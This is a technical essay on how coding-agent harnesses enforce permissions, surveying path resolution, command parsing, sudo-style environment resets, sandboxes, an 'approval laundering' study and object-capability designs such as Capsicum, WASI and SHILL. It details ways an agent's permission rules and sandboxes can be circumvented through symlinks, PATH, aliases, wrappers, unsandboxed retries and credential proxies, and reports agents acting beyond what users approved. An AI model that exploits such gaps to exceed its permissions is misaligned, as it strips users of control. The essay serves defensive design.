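Rajani and colleagues propose tracking provenance instead. Their system labels each value to record whose data influenced it, and blocks the deputy from writing attacker-influenced values to protected locations. One version tracks only direct copying and needs some restrictions on programs. The full version also tracks influence through a program's control flow. It prevents every attack covered by their definition without those restrictions, but adds more runtime overhead.

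Full tracking would be hard to use with a language model, because anything in the model's context may influence anything it writes. After the agent reads one untrusted file, the system would have to treat all the agent's later output as influenced by that file's author. *ToolFence* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, applies provenance more selectively and can require that a particular argument appear word for word in the user's request or come from a specified tool. That restricts who may choose a name, but a path copied exactly from the user's request can still lead through someone else's symlink.

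Some outside influence is also legitimate. The size of a customer's source file should affect the bill, and a repository's contents should affect an agent's edits. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer mark code as "endorsed", which exempts it from the definition. In a coding agent, the nearest equivalent is the user's approval of an edit, but that approval has the weakness seen in GhostApproval.

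## How far can rules on names be repaired?

Tracking who influenced every value would mean rebuilding a harness around provenance. Most repairs that vendors and researchers have tried are smaller changes that keep rules on names and either give the check more of the ambient execution state or pin that state before the command runs.

| Repair | Working directory | Environment variables | Aliases | Symlinks | PATH |
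|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve a path before checking it | Closed for the harness's file tools | Open | Open | Closed for the harness's file tools | Open |
| Parse the command | Catches changes written in the command | Catches changes written in the command | Catches standard aliases at most | Catches only files the command names | Catches changes written in the command |
| Start a fresh shell with a fixed environment | Fixed when the command starts | Closed, except for variables let through | Closed if no start-up file runs | Open | Fixes the list, but not what its directories contain |
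| Name the program by absolute path | Open | Open | Closed | Open | Closed for the first program |
| Add a hash of the program's contents | Open | Open | Closed | Closed for the program file | Closed for the first program |

### Resolving the path and showing the result

A harness can work out where a path leads and apply its rules to that location. The UT Austin slides give the example of a link, `exports/latest`, that sits inside a permitted folder but leads to a payroll folder elsewhere. A check on the path's text accepts it, while a check on the canonical path rejects it. The sample function in the slides then returns the canonical path, so what that path points to can still change between the check and the use.

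According to Anthropic, when a Claude Code file tool opens an approved file, it also confirms that the path still resolves to the approved location. This shortens the time in which the path could be redirected to another file, but eliminates it only if the tool inspects the file it has already opened.

GhostApproval showed that the user also needs to see the resolved path. Claude Code's Edit and Write tools now refuse to write to a path that is itself a symlink and direct the model to the link's target, so the model's next request has to contain the real path. A symlinked directory further up the path can still redirect a write. In auto mode, where a classifier normally reviews edits, Claude Code asks the user about any such write that would land outside the working directories, unless an allow rule covers it. The prompt shows the resolved path.

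Paths in the rules need resolving as well. On macOS, `/etc` is a symlink to `/private/etc`. Before version 2.1.268 of Claude Code, a deny rule written with `/etc` didn't cover a request that used `/private/etc`.

This repair works for files that the harness opens itself but helps little with shell commands. For example, a recursive search can read every file in a folder without naming any of them, so Claude Code's path deny rules don't block it.

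### Parsing the command

A parser can find commands that a plain text match would miss. Claude Code applies deny and ask rules to commands nested inside others, such as those in the body of a loop. It also matches rules against the command inside some wrappers, which are programs whose purpose is to run another command. For example, a rule for `npm test` still applies when the model runs it through `timeout`, which stops a command after a set time.

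Claude Code's list of wrappers is fixed and can't cover every wrapper. It leaves out tools such as `npx` and `docker exec`, which run a command in a particular development environment. A broad allow rule for one of these tools therefore permits whatever command follows. For some other wrappers, including `watch`, Claude Code ignores broad allow rules and requires the user to approve the exact command.

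When a command starts with a variable assignment, Claude Code's allow rules match only if the variable is on a list of known-safe ones, while its deny rules match whatever the variable is. As with Claude Code's rules for symlinks, doubt about whether a command is safe never gives the agent more permissions.

A parser can catch the changes of state that appear in the command itself. Claude Code asks for approval when an otherwise read-only command sets PATH or IFS, or when a change of directory makes it unclear which file the output will go to. It also asks when it can't fully parse a command, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. Asking in these cases avoids the mistake behind several of the parsing flaws, where a harness approved a command it had misread.

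For PowerShell, Claude Code converts common aliases to the commands they stand for before matching. This works because those aliases are standard, but the command's text still doesn't show user-defined aliases, inherited variables or what the directories on PATH contain.

### Fixing the environment in advance

A harness can also set the state instead of inspecting it. It can start each command in a new shell that loads no start-up file, with a known working directory, a short list of environment variables and a fixed PATH. This shrinks Σ, the set of states in which the rule has to give the right result.

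Unix administrators have long relied on a similar arrangement in sudo, a program that lets a user run permitted commands with another account's privileges, usually the administrator's. Because the user controls the environment in which sudo starts, sudo has to keep that environment from changing what the privileged command does. According to Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, a copy of the manual for sudo's policy file, the `env_reset` setting is on by default and gives each command a new, minimal environment. Sudo itself sets some variables, such as the home directory, and copies others from the user only if the policy permits them. An older manual on Sudo's own site calls this "effectively a whitelist".

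If an administrator turns off `env_reset`, sudo passes on every variable except those on a list of forbidden ones. The manual advises against this because nobody can list all the potentially dangerous variables. The `secure_path` setting replaces the user's PATH with a fixed list of directories.

Both settings have limits. An administrator can let individual variables through, and a user who is allowed to run all commands can also set variables for them. A fixed PATH is safe only if the directories on it are safe, as OpenClaw's developers found. Neither setting covers configuration files. If `docfmt` read its line width from a file in the current folder, a clean environment would not change the width it used.

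A harness's developers also have to remove variables that control which code libraries a program loads. Most operating systems discard these variables before sudo starts because sudo is a setuid program, but they don't do this for a harness, which is an ordinary program running under the user's account.

A minimal environment is also less convenient for a coding agent than for an administrative command, which seldom needs the user's personal settings. Development tools often depend on those settings to find the right version of a language or to log in to a service. Claude Code's sandbox can remove variables that hold credentials, but Anthropic says it has no built-in list, so it removes only the ones the user names. This is the deny-list approach that sudo's manual discourages. A separate setting removes credentials from every process Claude Code starts.

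### Pinning the program

A rule can also identify the program more precisely. In sudo's policy file, a command is normally a full path, so aliases and PATH don't affect the decision. The policy can instead name a directory, which permits every program directly inside it, so the rule again depends on who can write to that directory.

Arch Linux's manual says an administrator can also add a SHA-2 hash of the program to a sudo rule. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. Sudo applies the rule only if the file on disk has the listed hash, so a replacement at the same path doesn't match. If the rule included the hash of version 2 of `docfmt`, the technical writer would always get that version or an error.

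A rule that identifies a program by its hash stops matching every time the program is updated. If the system hashes the file and then looks it up again by name to run it, the name can lead to a different file by then. Ostia avoided this by starting programs from a file that was already open. The hash also doesn't cover the libraries and helper programs that the command loads, which the system may find through PATH and other environment variables.

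*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these repairs in ActiveSecHarness. Its central component, a reference monitor, checks every request against a policy before the request takes effect. The monitor uses canonical paths, passes on only a cleaned environment and blocks risky options of permitted programs. It also records hashes of the harness's own tools and blocks any tool that has changed.

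They compared the monitor with two alternatives on 132 attack cases and 120 harmless calls.

| Check | Attacks blocked | Harmless calls refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text patterns | 43.9% | 0% | Not given |
| A small language model acting as judge | 100% | 98.3% | 142.3 milliseconds |
| ActiveSecHarness's monitor | 93.9% | 0% | 0.03 milliseconds |

The monitor blocked every attack in the set after the team studied its misses and revised it, but that result is weak evidence of how it would handle new attacks. The same people designed the monitor and the cases, and many of the cases test other things, such as malicious archives and weak passwords. Even so, the gap between 43.9% and 93.9% is large enough to suggest that checking resolved objects works much better than matching text.

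### What a permitted command starts in turn

With all these repairs, a harness could identify exactly which program was about to run, in which folder and with which variables. If that program were a permitted test runner, the harness still couldn't determine what the command would do, because a test runner executes whatever code it finds in the project's tests.

The command string and the runner stay the same while the tests change. In the earlier notation, s is constant, but E(s, σ) depends on the contents of every file the runner loads. An agent that is allowed to edit the project and run its tests can therefore run any code it can write, although neither permission seems dangerous by itself. The same is true of build tools, package managers and language interpreters.

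Hashing the project's files as well wouldn't solve this, since the agent's job is to change them and the user would have to approve the tests again after every edit. Having the harness analyse the code before running it wouldn't fully solve it either, because Rice's theorem implies that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever write outside a given folder, for example. An analyser could refuse any code it couldn't verify, but it would then refuse many ordinary test suites.

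After an agent has read a bug report from an outsider, ActiveSecHarness (Hegelich and colleagues) lets it run tests only in an environment cut off from the network, and blocks arbitrary shell commands.

### "Approval Laundering" and its token

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft dated 22 September, measures how often Claude Code performs an action that differs from the one the user approved. It also tests a defence that ties each approval to a particular agent and session. The tests involve no attacker or injected instructions.

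Wang represents an approval as a grant G and a later tool call as c:

G = (principal, agent, session, tool, scope)

c = (agent, session, tool, arguments)

The principal is the person who gave the approval, and the scope is the approved pattern. D_G(c) is true if the grant covers the call. E(c, σ) is the set of effects that the call has in state σ, and Perm_G(c) is the set of effects that the grant permits. "Approval laundering" occurs when the harness carries out c without asking again and at least one of these conditions holds:

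- D_G(c) is false.
- E(c, σ) ⊄ Perm_G(c), meaning that the call has some effect the grant doesn't permit.

The second condition closely resembles the earlier definition of an unsound rule. The first adds the question of who is using the approval and when.

A harness can test the first condition by comparing recorded values, such as the agent's identity, but it can't test the second this way because the effects occur after the harness allows the call.

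Wang's defence, the Approval Token, is a code computed with a secret key from seven values: the principal, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. If the user approves a pattern, the token contains the pattern in place of the arguments, because the exact command is not yet known. Before each call, a checking program recomputes the code from the call's values and refuses the call if no valid token matches.

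The tests covered six classes of failure, one in two variants, with 19 or 20 usable runs for each. Wang evaluated the token by replaying 118 recorded runs through the checking program.

| Class | What goes wrong | Failures without the token | Failures with the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A command that fits the approved pattern reaches something the pattern doesn't mention | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
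| Argument | An approved command has wider effects than its arguments describe | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Session | An approval from one session takes effect in a later one | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Delegation | A second agent uses the first agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Tool (another tool) | The agent achieves a similar effect with an unapproved tool | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Tool (PATH) | An approved command name leads to a different program | 20 of 20 | Not replayed |
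| Description | The description shown to the user omits what the command touches | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The token removed all the session and delegation failures. Wang compared the results with McNemar's exact test, which considers only the runs whose outcome changed. All 18 changes for delegation were in the same direction, which would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)¹⁸, or about 0.000008, if changes in either direction were equally likely. Only one run changed for arguments, which is no evidence of a real difference. The token rejected that run because the command differed slightly from the approved text, although Claude Code's own matcher had accepted it.

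The token had no effect on scope failures because the approved values and the values in the call were identical, and only the effects differed. The token should also make no difference in the PATH case, since it contains the command's name but not the program that name resolves to. This is a prediction, because Wang added that case later and didn't replay it. In one PATH run without the token, the model decided against making an unauthorised change, but the command it had just run had already made that change.

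The failure rates don't measure how often such failures occur in ordinary work, because Wang built the environments to make them possible. The rates also depend on Wang's definition of what each approval permits. Under that definition, approving a test command doesn't cover certain files that the project's scripts read. Many developers would probably say it does, and would therefore see the scope result as normal operation. The session result relies on an artificial record of an earlier session, because Claude Code's saved rules don't record which session created them.

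All the runs used one version of Claude Code and one model. They also inherited the test machine's settings and, in the main study, its summary of a previous session, so they weren't fully independent. In six further live runs, the token blocked every session and delegation failure, but the agent never completed its task. Wang hasn't yet shown that the token can allow a legitimate handover while blocking an unauthorised one.

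The prototype stores its secret key in a file that the agent's account can read, so the protection works only if the agent does not use its ambient authority to obtain the key.

A harness that recorded the state when the user approved a command, and asked again if that state changed, would have caught none of the measured cases, because the state that caused each failure was already there when the user approved. Wang argues that a harness would have to work out in advance what a command will do in the current state, and leaves this as an open problem.

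Wang also tried to repeat the tests on Codex version 0.154.0, but its scriptable mode appeared to have no approval step for individual calls. Once the user chose a sandboxing level, every call within that level ran.

### A boundary around objects

A sandbox limits what a command's processes can do, without having to predict what the command will do. The operating system enforces those limits each time a process tries to open a file or make a connection. By then, the shell has expanded any alias and searched PATH, and the system has resolved the path and any symlinks in it. The limits also cover the indirect effects of a command, such as those of other programs it starts, which no rule on the command string can cover.

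Let B be the set of effects that the sandbox permits, and let P be the set that a rule's author is willing to permit. If the sandbox works, E(s, σ) ∈ B for every string s and every state σ. Any rule is then sound if B ⊆ P, and nobody has to consider the states one by one.

In practice, B is usually much larger than P. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write anywhere in the working directory and read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. None of the five `docfmt` mishaps would break those limits. The alias would still overwrite the page, because the page is in the working directory, and the link would still lead to the unfinished draft. The writer could prevent both by making `docs` read-only and `drafts` unreadable. The default limits mainly prevent damage to files elsewhere on the computer.

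The sandbox an agent uses depends on the operating system. On macOS, Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing framework. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process its own restricted view of the file system and network. Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) found that Codex on Linux restricted file access with Landlock, a kernel feature, and cut off the network with seccomp, which blocks chosen system calls. OpenAI now tells Linux users to install bubblewrap. Codex runs the first copy it finds on PATH, so setting up the sandbox also involves looking up a name.

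Sandboxing has been harder on Windows. In its account of building Codex's sandbox there, OpenAI says it rejected the built-in option of marking the workspace as "low integrity" because any low-integrity process on the machine could then have written to it, not just Codex's restricted processes. According to the UT Austin slides, Codex on Windows now runs commands under separate accounts with few privileges, or under a restricted form of the user's own account if an administrator hasn't set those up.

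Codex turns its sandbox on in its default permissions mode, while Claude Code requires the user to turn it on. Claude Code has no sandbox for commands that run directly on Windows. On other systems, if the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting. A user who believes the sandbox is on may therefore be protected only by the permission rules.

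A sandbox also has to protect its own configuration, or a command could loosen the limits for the next one. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code stops commands from changing Claude Code's settings, the shell's start-up files in the working directory and the scripts that git runs automatically, even in folders where commands can otherwise write. On Linux, if one of these files doesn't exist yet, the sandbox puts an empty read-only file in its place while the command runs, so that the system has a file to protect.

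### What the boundary leaves open

Claude Code's sandbox does not cover the built-in file tools, hooks (commands that the user has set to run at certain points), or local servers that connect the agent to other tools. The hooks and servers run with the user's full access. The vulnerability CVE-2026-39861 let a sandboxed process use a link to affect a write made outside the sandbox.

A user can avoid this division by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, which puts the file tools, hooks and servers inside the boundary too. Anthropic warns that an agent with write access to the project's code can still alter it. If someone later runs that code outside the boundary, it runs with that person's access.

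Exceptions to the sandbox bring back rules on names. Some tools don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so users can list commands to run outside it. Claude Code matches this list against the command's text. If a listed command runs a script from the workspace, the agent can edit the script and then run it with the user's full access. Claude may also retry a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside, and an allow rule that matches the command approves the retry without a prompt. Users can turn these retries off.

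Other programs on the same machine can act for a sandboxed process, much as background services did for programs under Janus. Anthropic gives the example of Docker, which manages containers. A sandboxed command that can send requests to Docker effectively has access to the whole machine, because Docker runs outside the sandbox.

Rules on host names have a similar weakness. Claude Code sends sandboxed commands' connections through a proxy, a program that checks each requested host name against a list. By default, the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. If the user permits a site where anyone can store files, such as GitHub, a command can upload private data there without contacting a forbidden host.

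Valid credentials are an even harder problem, because a local sandbox doesn't control what happens on a remote server. If a command can reach a service and holds a token for it, the service will do whatever the token permits, such as deleting a project. Claude Code can hide the token by giving the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to approved hosts. This stops the command from stealing the token but not from using it. The proxy can then become a confused deputy, because it adds the user's authority to whatever the command requests.

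Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a narrower arrangement for GitHub that attaches the token after confirming that the push goes only to the configured branch. This ties the credential to one branch as well as one host. But the check is specific to git, and other services would need checks that fit their own operations.

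## How would an object-capability design treat the same five cases?

An object-capability design grants every right as narrowly as Anthropic's GitHub arrangement, which lets a command push to only one branch. A program starts with no access to files, other programs or the network, and can use only the objects that someone passes to it.

### Authority that comes only from references

Dennis and Van Horn (1966) proposed capabilities for computers that run many users' programs at once. In their design, the system keeps a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each capability points to one object, such as a block of stored data, and records what the computation may do with it, for instance read it but not change it. A program uses the object by giving the capability's position in the list.

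A program refers to a capability by its number on the program's own list of capabilities, and a number with no entry causes an error. The program therefore can't forge a capability by making up a number, whereas any program can make up a path.

One computation can start another and give it some of its own capabilities, with the same rights or fewer. For example, it can pass on the right to run a program without the right to read the program's code. It can't pass on a right it doesn't have. Dennis and Van Horn wanted this mainly for debugging, because a program under test probably contains mistakes and shouldn't be able to damage the user's permanent files. A command written by a language model calls for similar caution.

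Their paper also describes an early version of the `docfmt` problem. Suppose a program refers to its files by short names, and the system completes each one with the name of whoever is running the program. If a second user borrows the program, the same short names lead to that user's unrelated files, or to nothing. Dennis and Van Horn called these "false names". Their solution was to look up each short name in a directory for which the program holds a capability. A borrowed program would receive one capability for the directory of its own files and another for the borrower's directory, so its names would no longer depend on who ran it.

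The 1966 design made one exception, in which a global name that anyone could write still carried some authority. Any computation could request another user's top-level directory by giving that user's name, and could then reach whatever the user had marked as free to share.

The object-capability model has no such exception. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, describes a program as a set of objects that can affect one another only by sending messages along references. As with Hardy's capabilities, holding a reference is enough to use the object. Miller lists four ways in which one object, Bob, can come to hold a reference to another, Carol:

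- Bob already has the reference when the system starts.
- Bob creates Carol.
- Someone who has a reference to Carol creates Bob and supplies Bob with it.
- Someone who has references to both sends Bob a message that contains the reference to Carol.

Knowing Carol's name doesn't help Bob, because a name is only data. Miller sums up the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no references link two groups of objects, the groups can never affect each other. Anyone can find the limit of what a program can affect by following the references it holds.

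Miller illustrates the difference from ordinary practice with two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program receives two strings and opens the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no other access to the user's files. Unix gives both programs all of the user's authority, although only `cp` needs it. Most commands that a coding agent writes work like `cp`.

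A plain reference gives full and permanent access to its object. To grant less, the holder shares a reference to an intermediary instead of the object itself. One such intermediary is the "caretaker", which Miller traces to a 1974 work by Redell. It forwards every message to the object until its creator switches it off. Habitat Chronicles describes others that forward only read requests, or that cover a single folder of a larger file system. A harness could use a caretaker to end an approval when the session ends, whereas Claude Code's saved rules also apply to later sessions.

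The model also restricts how new programs start. Whoever starts a program must supply all of its references, and can therefore withhold any of them. Miller calls a name in a program's code a "magic name" if the system automatically connects it to a source of authority. Ordinary Unix has many magic names, because its system calls let every program open files by path, whatever its creator passed to it. Without magic names, programs must pass every capability through each call along the way, and *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls traditional capability designs awkward for this reason.

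The model can be compared with a sandbox in the earlier notation. Let C be the set of capabilities that a program receives, and let B(C) be every effect it could cause with them and with whatever else it can obtain through them. The state σ can still influence what the program does, but the effect always falls within B(C). The grant is therefore safe if

B(C) ⊆ P,

where P is again the set of effects that the user is willing to permit. A sandbox has to meet the same condition, but its limits usually stay fixed for a whole session. Miller objects to fixed policies because people often can't know in advance what a program will need, and its needs change as it runs. With capabilities, C can be different for every request. Passing one page to `docfmt` tells it which page to format and gives it access to that page, so nobody has to write a separate rule.

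### Directory handles on Linux, Capsicum and WASI

A Unix file descriptor is close to a capability, and Ostia used descriptors to pass open files to confined programs. A process can also hold a descriptor for a directory. The system call `openat` takes a directory descriptor and a path, and starts the lookup in that directory instead of the working directory.

A directory handle alone doesn't confine the lookup. According to the Linux manual page *openat2(2)*, the system ignores the handle if the path is absolute. A relative path can also leave the directory through a symlink or through "..", which refers to the parent directory. Linux 5.6 added `openat2`, which has flags that restrict the lookup.

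| Flag | Effect on the lookup |
|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Fails if any step leaves the directory, and rejects absolute paths and absolute symlinks |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | Treats the directory as the root of the file system, so absolute paths and symlinks start from there |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | Fails at any symlink |
| `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` | Fails at "magic links", special links found mostly in `/proc` that can lead out of a container |
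| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Fails where another file system, or a folder from elsewhere, is mounted inside the directory |

With `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the kernel checks each step of the path lookup as it happens, then returns the open file. The second assumption in Dean and Hu's theorem, that no single call can both check a file and acquire it, therefore no longer holds. If another process moves folders during the lookup and the kernel can't be sure that a ".." stayed inside the directory, the call fails and the program can try again.

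The details are easy to get wrong. FreeBSD had a similar flag before Linux did, but a bug made it "effectively insecure", according to the manual page. FreeBSD 13 replaced the flag with one that works like Linux's.

`openat2` protects only programs that use it, so `docfmt` could still open any path with an ordinary call. In an object-capability system, the operating system must also take the ordinary calls away.

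Capsicum, published in 2010, does this on FreeBSD. A program opens the files and directories it needs and then enters "capability mode", in which the kernel refuses calls that rely on global names such as absolute paths. The program can still use the descriptors it holds, open files beneath directories it has open, and receive more descriptors from other processes. A descriptor's rights can be limited, for example to reading only. Any process the program starts is also in capability mode.

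WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, does not provide the ordinary calls. WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs, and a program in this format can reach the outside world only through functions that its host supplies. A host that supports WASI opens chosen directories before the program starts and gives it their handles, called preopened directories. The program's standard library turns a path such as `docs/intro.md` into a lookup beneath one of these handles. The host also chooses the program's arguments and environment variables.

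### The docs folder with capabilities

Suppose the technical writer uses a harness built on these principles. The writer starts it in `guide`, where a short, trusted launcher opens the `docs` folder for reading, the program file of `docfmt` version 2 for running, and the screen for output. The agent can use only these three capabilities. When it asks for a page to be formatted, the harness looks up the page beneath the `docs` handle with `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. It then starts `docfmt` with the open page, the output and a line width of 80. The operating system lets `docfmt` open only the code libraries it needs beyond what it was given.

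**Working directory.** The agent has no working directory to change. Its handle refers to the `docs` folder that the launcher opened, even if someone renames that folder. The agent has no capability for `guide/first-edition`, which contains the old introduction. But the launcher still had to find `docs` by name, and if the writer had started it in `guide/first-edition`, every later request would have used the old edition. The working directory therefore still matters, but only once, at launch, when the writer chooses it. A carelessly written harness could also bring the problem back, because `openat2` accepts a special value meaning "use the current directory" in place of a handle.

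**Environment variable.** `docfmt` receives only the values that its caller supplies, so the width is 80 unless the harness passes something else. On Unix, the usual ways of starting a program copy all the caller's variables to it, so the harness has to build a new set. If an unwanted variable gets through, its value is only data and gives `docfmt` no new access. For example, a variable that names a folder of code libraries can't make `docfmt` load a library from a folder it can't open, but it could still make `docfmt` choose the wrong one of two libraries that it can open.

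**Alias.** No shell reads the request, so no alias can add the "save" option. Even if the harness added the option by mistake, `docfmt` couldn't overwrite the page, because it received read-only access. This second protection would be missing if the harness opened pages with write access for convenience.

**Symbolic link.** If `docs/intro.md` is a link into `drafts`, the lookup fails and the agent gets an error instead of the unfinished page. Whether a link between two pages in `docs` works depends on the implementation. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` blocks only symlinks that lead out of the directory, as a comment in Android's copy of the Linux source confirms, so the agent could still get a different page from the one it named. `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` would prevent that, but the manual page warns that symlinks are very widely used and that refusing all of them can break systems that worked before.

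With `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, the kernel would treat `docs` as the root and look for the link's `drafts` folder inside it, rather than returning an error immediately. If it found one, the agent would get a page that nobody intended.

None of these flags detects a hard link, which is a second directory entry for the same file and involves no redirection. If a page in `drafts` has a hard link in `docs`, the lookup treats it as an ordinary file in `docs`. If an administrator mounts the `drafts` folder inside `docs`, the lookup will enter it unless the harness also sets `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`.

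**PATH.** The harness starts the program file that the launcher opened, much as Ostia did, so the order of directories in PATH doesn't matter at that point. But if the launcher found that file by searching PATH, it could have opened version 1. If an update later puts a new file in the old one's place, the capability still refers to the old file, but if the update rewrites the old file, the capability refers to the new contents. If `docfmt` starts a helper program by name, the operating system has to search for the helper among the files `docfmt` can reach.

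| Part of the state | Result with capabilities | What the result still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Working directory | The current introduction, whatever the agent did earlier | Where the writer started the launcher |
| Environment variable | Lines wrapped at the width the harness passes | Whether the harness builds a new set of variables |
| Alias | A printed copy, with the page unchanged | Whether the harness opens pages for reading only |
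| Symbolic link | An error if the link leads out of `docs` | How the harness treats links inside `docs`, hard links and mounted folders |
| PATH | The program file that the launcher opened | How the launcher found the file, and how `docfmt` finds its helpers |

This design still uses names, but the launcher resolves most of them once, before the agent has read any untrusted text, and the agent's later actions can't change the results. The agent still supplies some names, such as `intro.md`, but these can lead only to objects inside a folder that the writer has already given it. Any mistake the launcher makes affects every later request, so the launcher has to be short and simple enough for someone to check.

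### SHILL, a shell language without ambient authority

*SHILL* (Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues, 2014) presents a scripting language for FreeBSD built on these lines. Its scripts are either "ambient" or "capability-safe". An ambient script, like the launcher in the `docfmt` example, runs with the user's authority and can turn paths into capabilities, but it can do little else except pass them to capability-safe scripts. These do the work, with only the authority of the capabilities they receive.

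A SHILL script handles a capability for a file where an ordinary script would handle the string "dog.jpg". It can use a directory capability to look up a file in that directory, but only one name at a time, and it can't use ".." to reach the parent. It also can't save a capability in a file or a shared variable for another script to pick up.

Each function that a capability-safe script offers to others has a contract that states which resources the function needs and what it may do with them. One of the paper's examples is a script that grades a student's OCaml programming homework.

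| What the grading script receives | What it may do with it |
|---|---|
| The student's source file | Read it |
| The folder of tests | Read it |
| A working folder | Create subfolders and do anything inside them |
| The grade log | Write to it |
| A package of capabilities for OCaml | Run the OCaml compiler |

Someone who reads this contract can tell, without reading the script, that the student's program won't alter the tests or use the network. SHILL enforces the contract by wrapping each capability in an intermediary that allows only the listed operations, much like Redell's caretaker. If the script tries anything else, SHILL stops it and reports which part broke the contract. The language distinguishes 24 rights over files and folders and seven over network connections.

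Scripts also have to run ordinary programs, which aren't written to use capabilities. SHILL starts each one in a sandbox that a kernel module enforces. The module labels files, folders and connections with the sandbox's rights over them, and checks those labels when the program makes a relevant system call. Any programs that the sandboxed program starts run in the same sandbox, so the limits apply to them too.

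Moore and colleagues tested SHILL on four tasks. Each solution has an ambient script and a capability-safe script that contains the contracts.

| Task | What the contracts guarantee | Lines in the ambient script | Lines in the capability-safe script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading homework | A student's program can't read another student's work or results | 16 | 78, including 6 of contracts |
| Installing the Emacs editor | Only the download step can use the network, and only the install step can write to the installation folder | 114 | 91, including 45 of contracts |
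| Running the Apache web server | The server can only read its settings and web pages, and can only write to its logs | 27 | 30, including 20 of contracts |
| Searching source files for a word | The search program opens exactly the files that the script selected | 9 | 60, including 11 of contracts |

The last task resembles the problem with permission rules. Moore and colleagues first ran `find` and `grep` in one sandbox. `find` selects files and passes their paths to `grep`, which opens them. By then, a path may lead to a different file, and the sandbox would allow `grep` to open it if it was in the same source folder. In the second version, a SHILL script selected the files and started `grep` in a new sandbox for each one, with a capability for that file alone.

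They ran each task 50 times and compared it with the same task without SHILL. Most took between about the same time and 1.21 times as long. There were three exceptions:

- Downloading Emacs took 1.73 times as long.
- Uninstalling Emacs took 6.61 times as long.
- The search with a separate sandbox for each file took 6.01 times as long.

The first two mostly reflect a fixed overhead. Uninstalling took 0.82 seconds, 0.65 of them spent starting Racket, the language system on which SHILL runs. The search had to create 15,292 sandboxes and took 61 seconds. Setting up the sandboxes took 18 of those seconds, a little over a millisecond each. Checking contracts and running `grep` inside the sandboxes took most of the rest.

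These slowdowns would probably matter little for an agent that starts one command at a time, since a language model usually needs seconds to write each command. Compiling software, the slowest case for Ostia, was also within the normal range for SHILL. But SHILL was a research prototype, and the measurements come from one server running FreeBSD 9.2.

### Packaging authority for ordinary programs

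The main practical objection to object-capability designs is that existing programs aren't written to receive capabilities. They look for their libraries in standard folders, their settings in the user's home directory, and their helper programs on PATH. In SHILL, even `cat`, one of the simplest Unix programs, needed eight capabilities for libraries and configuration files, besides those for the program itself, its input and its output. A contract that listed all eight would be tedious to write and hard to read.

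SHILL groups such capabilities into a "wallet". To fill one, the ambient script supplies a list of folders to search for programs, in the same format as PATH, and a similar list for libraries. SHILL turns these lists into capabilities for the folders. When a script needs a program, SHILL's library searches the folders for it, identifies the code libraries it requires, and collects capabilities for those too. The script can then run the program by name, but all its authority comes from capabilities that the user supplied.

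A wallet therefore brings back a search path, but the user chooses its folders in the ambient script, and no program can add another later. The order and contents of the folders matter again. If the folder with version 1 of `docfmt` came first, the wallet would supply version 1. OpenClaw's developers also had to decide which folders to trust.

Unmodified programs also keep opening files by path. When a SHILL script passes a file to one of them, SHILL has to convert the capability back into a path, which the program then resolves itself. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that sandboxed programs can still be confused deputies for this reason, although only within the sandbox's capabilities. They had to relax the ban on ".." inside sandboxes because the ban would have broken many existing programs. A sandboxed program can follow ".." out of a folder, but gains no rights over the parent folder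 by doing so.

Moore and colleagues needed some trial and error to find out what access the programs in their grading script required. They found that they had left out the right to look up files in the submissions folder, then that the OCaml compiler needed a library folder missing from the wallet, and then that another OCaml tool had to write to the system's temporary folder. They solved the last problem with a contract that let each program access only the temporary files it had created. To help with writing contracts, SHILL has a debugging mode that grants and records all the access a program requests. A user who copied that record into a contract without reading it would be approving requests by reflex, as people do with an agent's permission prompts.

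Capsicum leaves this work to the program's developers, who have to rewrite the program so that it opens everything it needs before it enters capability mode, or asks another process for it afterwards. The people who know the program best then decide what authority it keeps, and its users have nothing to configure. But this doesn't help with a program that nobody has adapted, and a coding agent may call dozens of those in a day. Moore and colleagues point out that SHILL can express some limits that Capsicum can't, such as permission to create files in a folder and delete only those files.

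WASI requires developers to compile a program to WebAssembly, and its standard library hides much of the difference from them. In its early versions, a program could not start another program. That ruled out many transitive effects, but also ordinary build tools and test runners, which often start other programs.

### What a capability for an interpreter gives back

An interpreter is a program that carries out instructions it reads from elsewhere, such as Bash or Python. In Miller's model, an interpreter whose creator gives it no references can run any code without affecting anything outside itself. An interpreter's authority comes from the references it receives, and a useful interpreter needs many of them, for libraries, helper programs, temporary storage and the files it is supposed to work on.

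Suppose the writer gives the agent a capability for Bash instead of one for `docfmt`, along with write access to `guide` and a wallet containing both versions of the formatter. Bash resolves names using its own working directory, variables, aliases and search path. Every mishap from the original example can then happen again, because Bash has all the capabilities they require. The agent still can't reach the rest of the computer, so the writer has roughly the protection of a well-configured sandbox.

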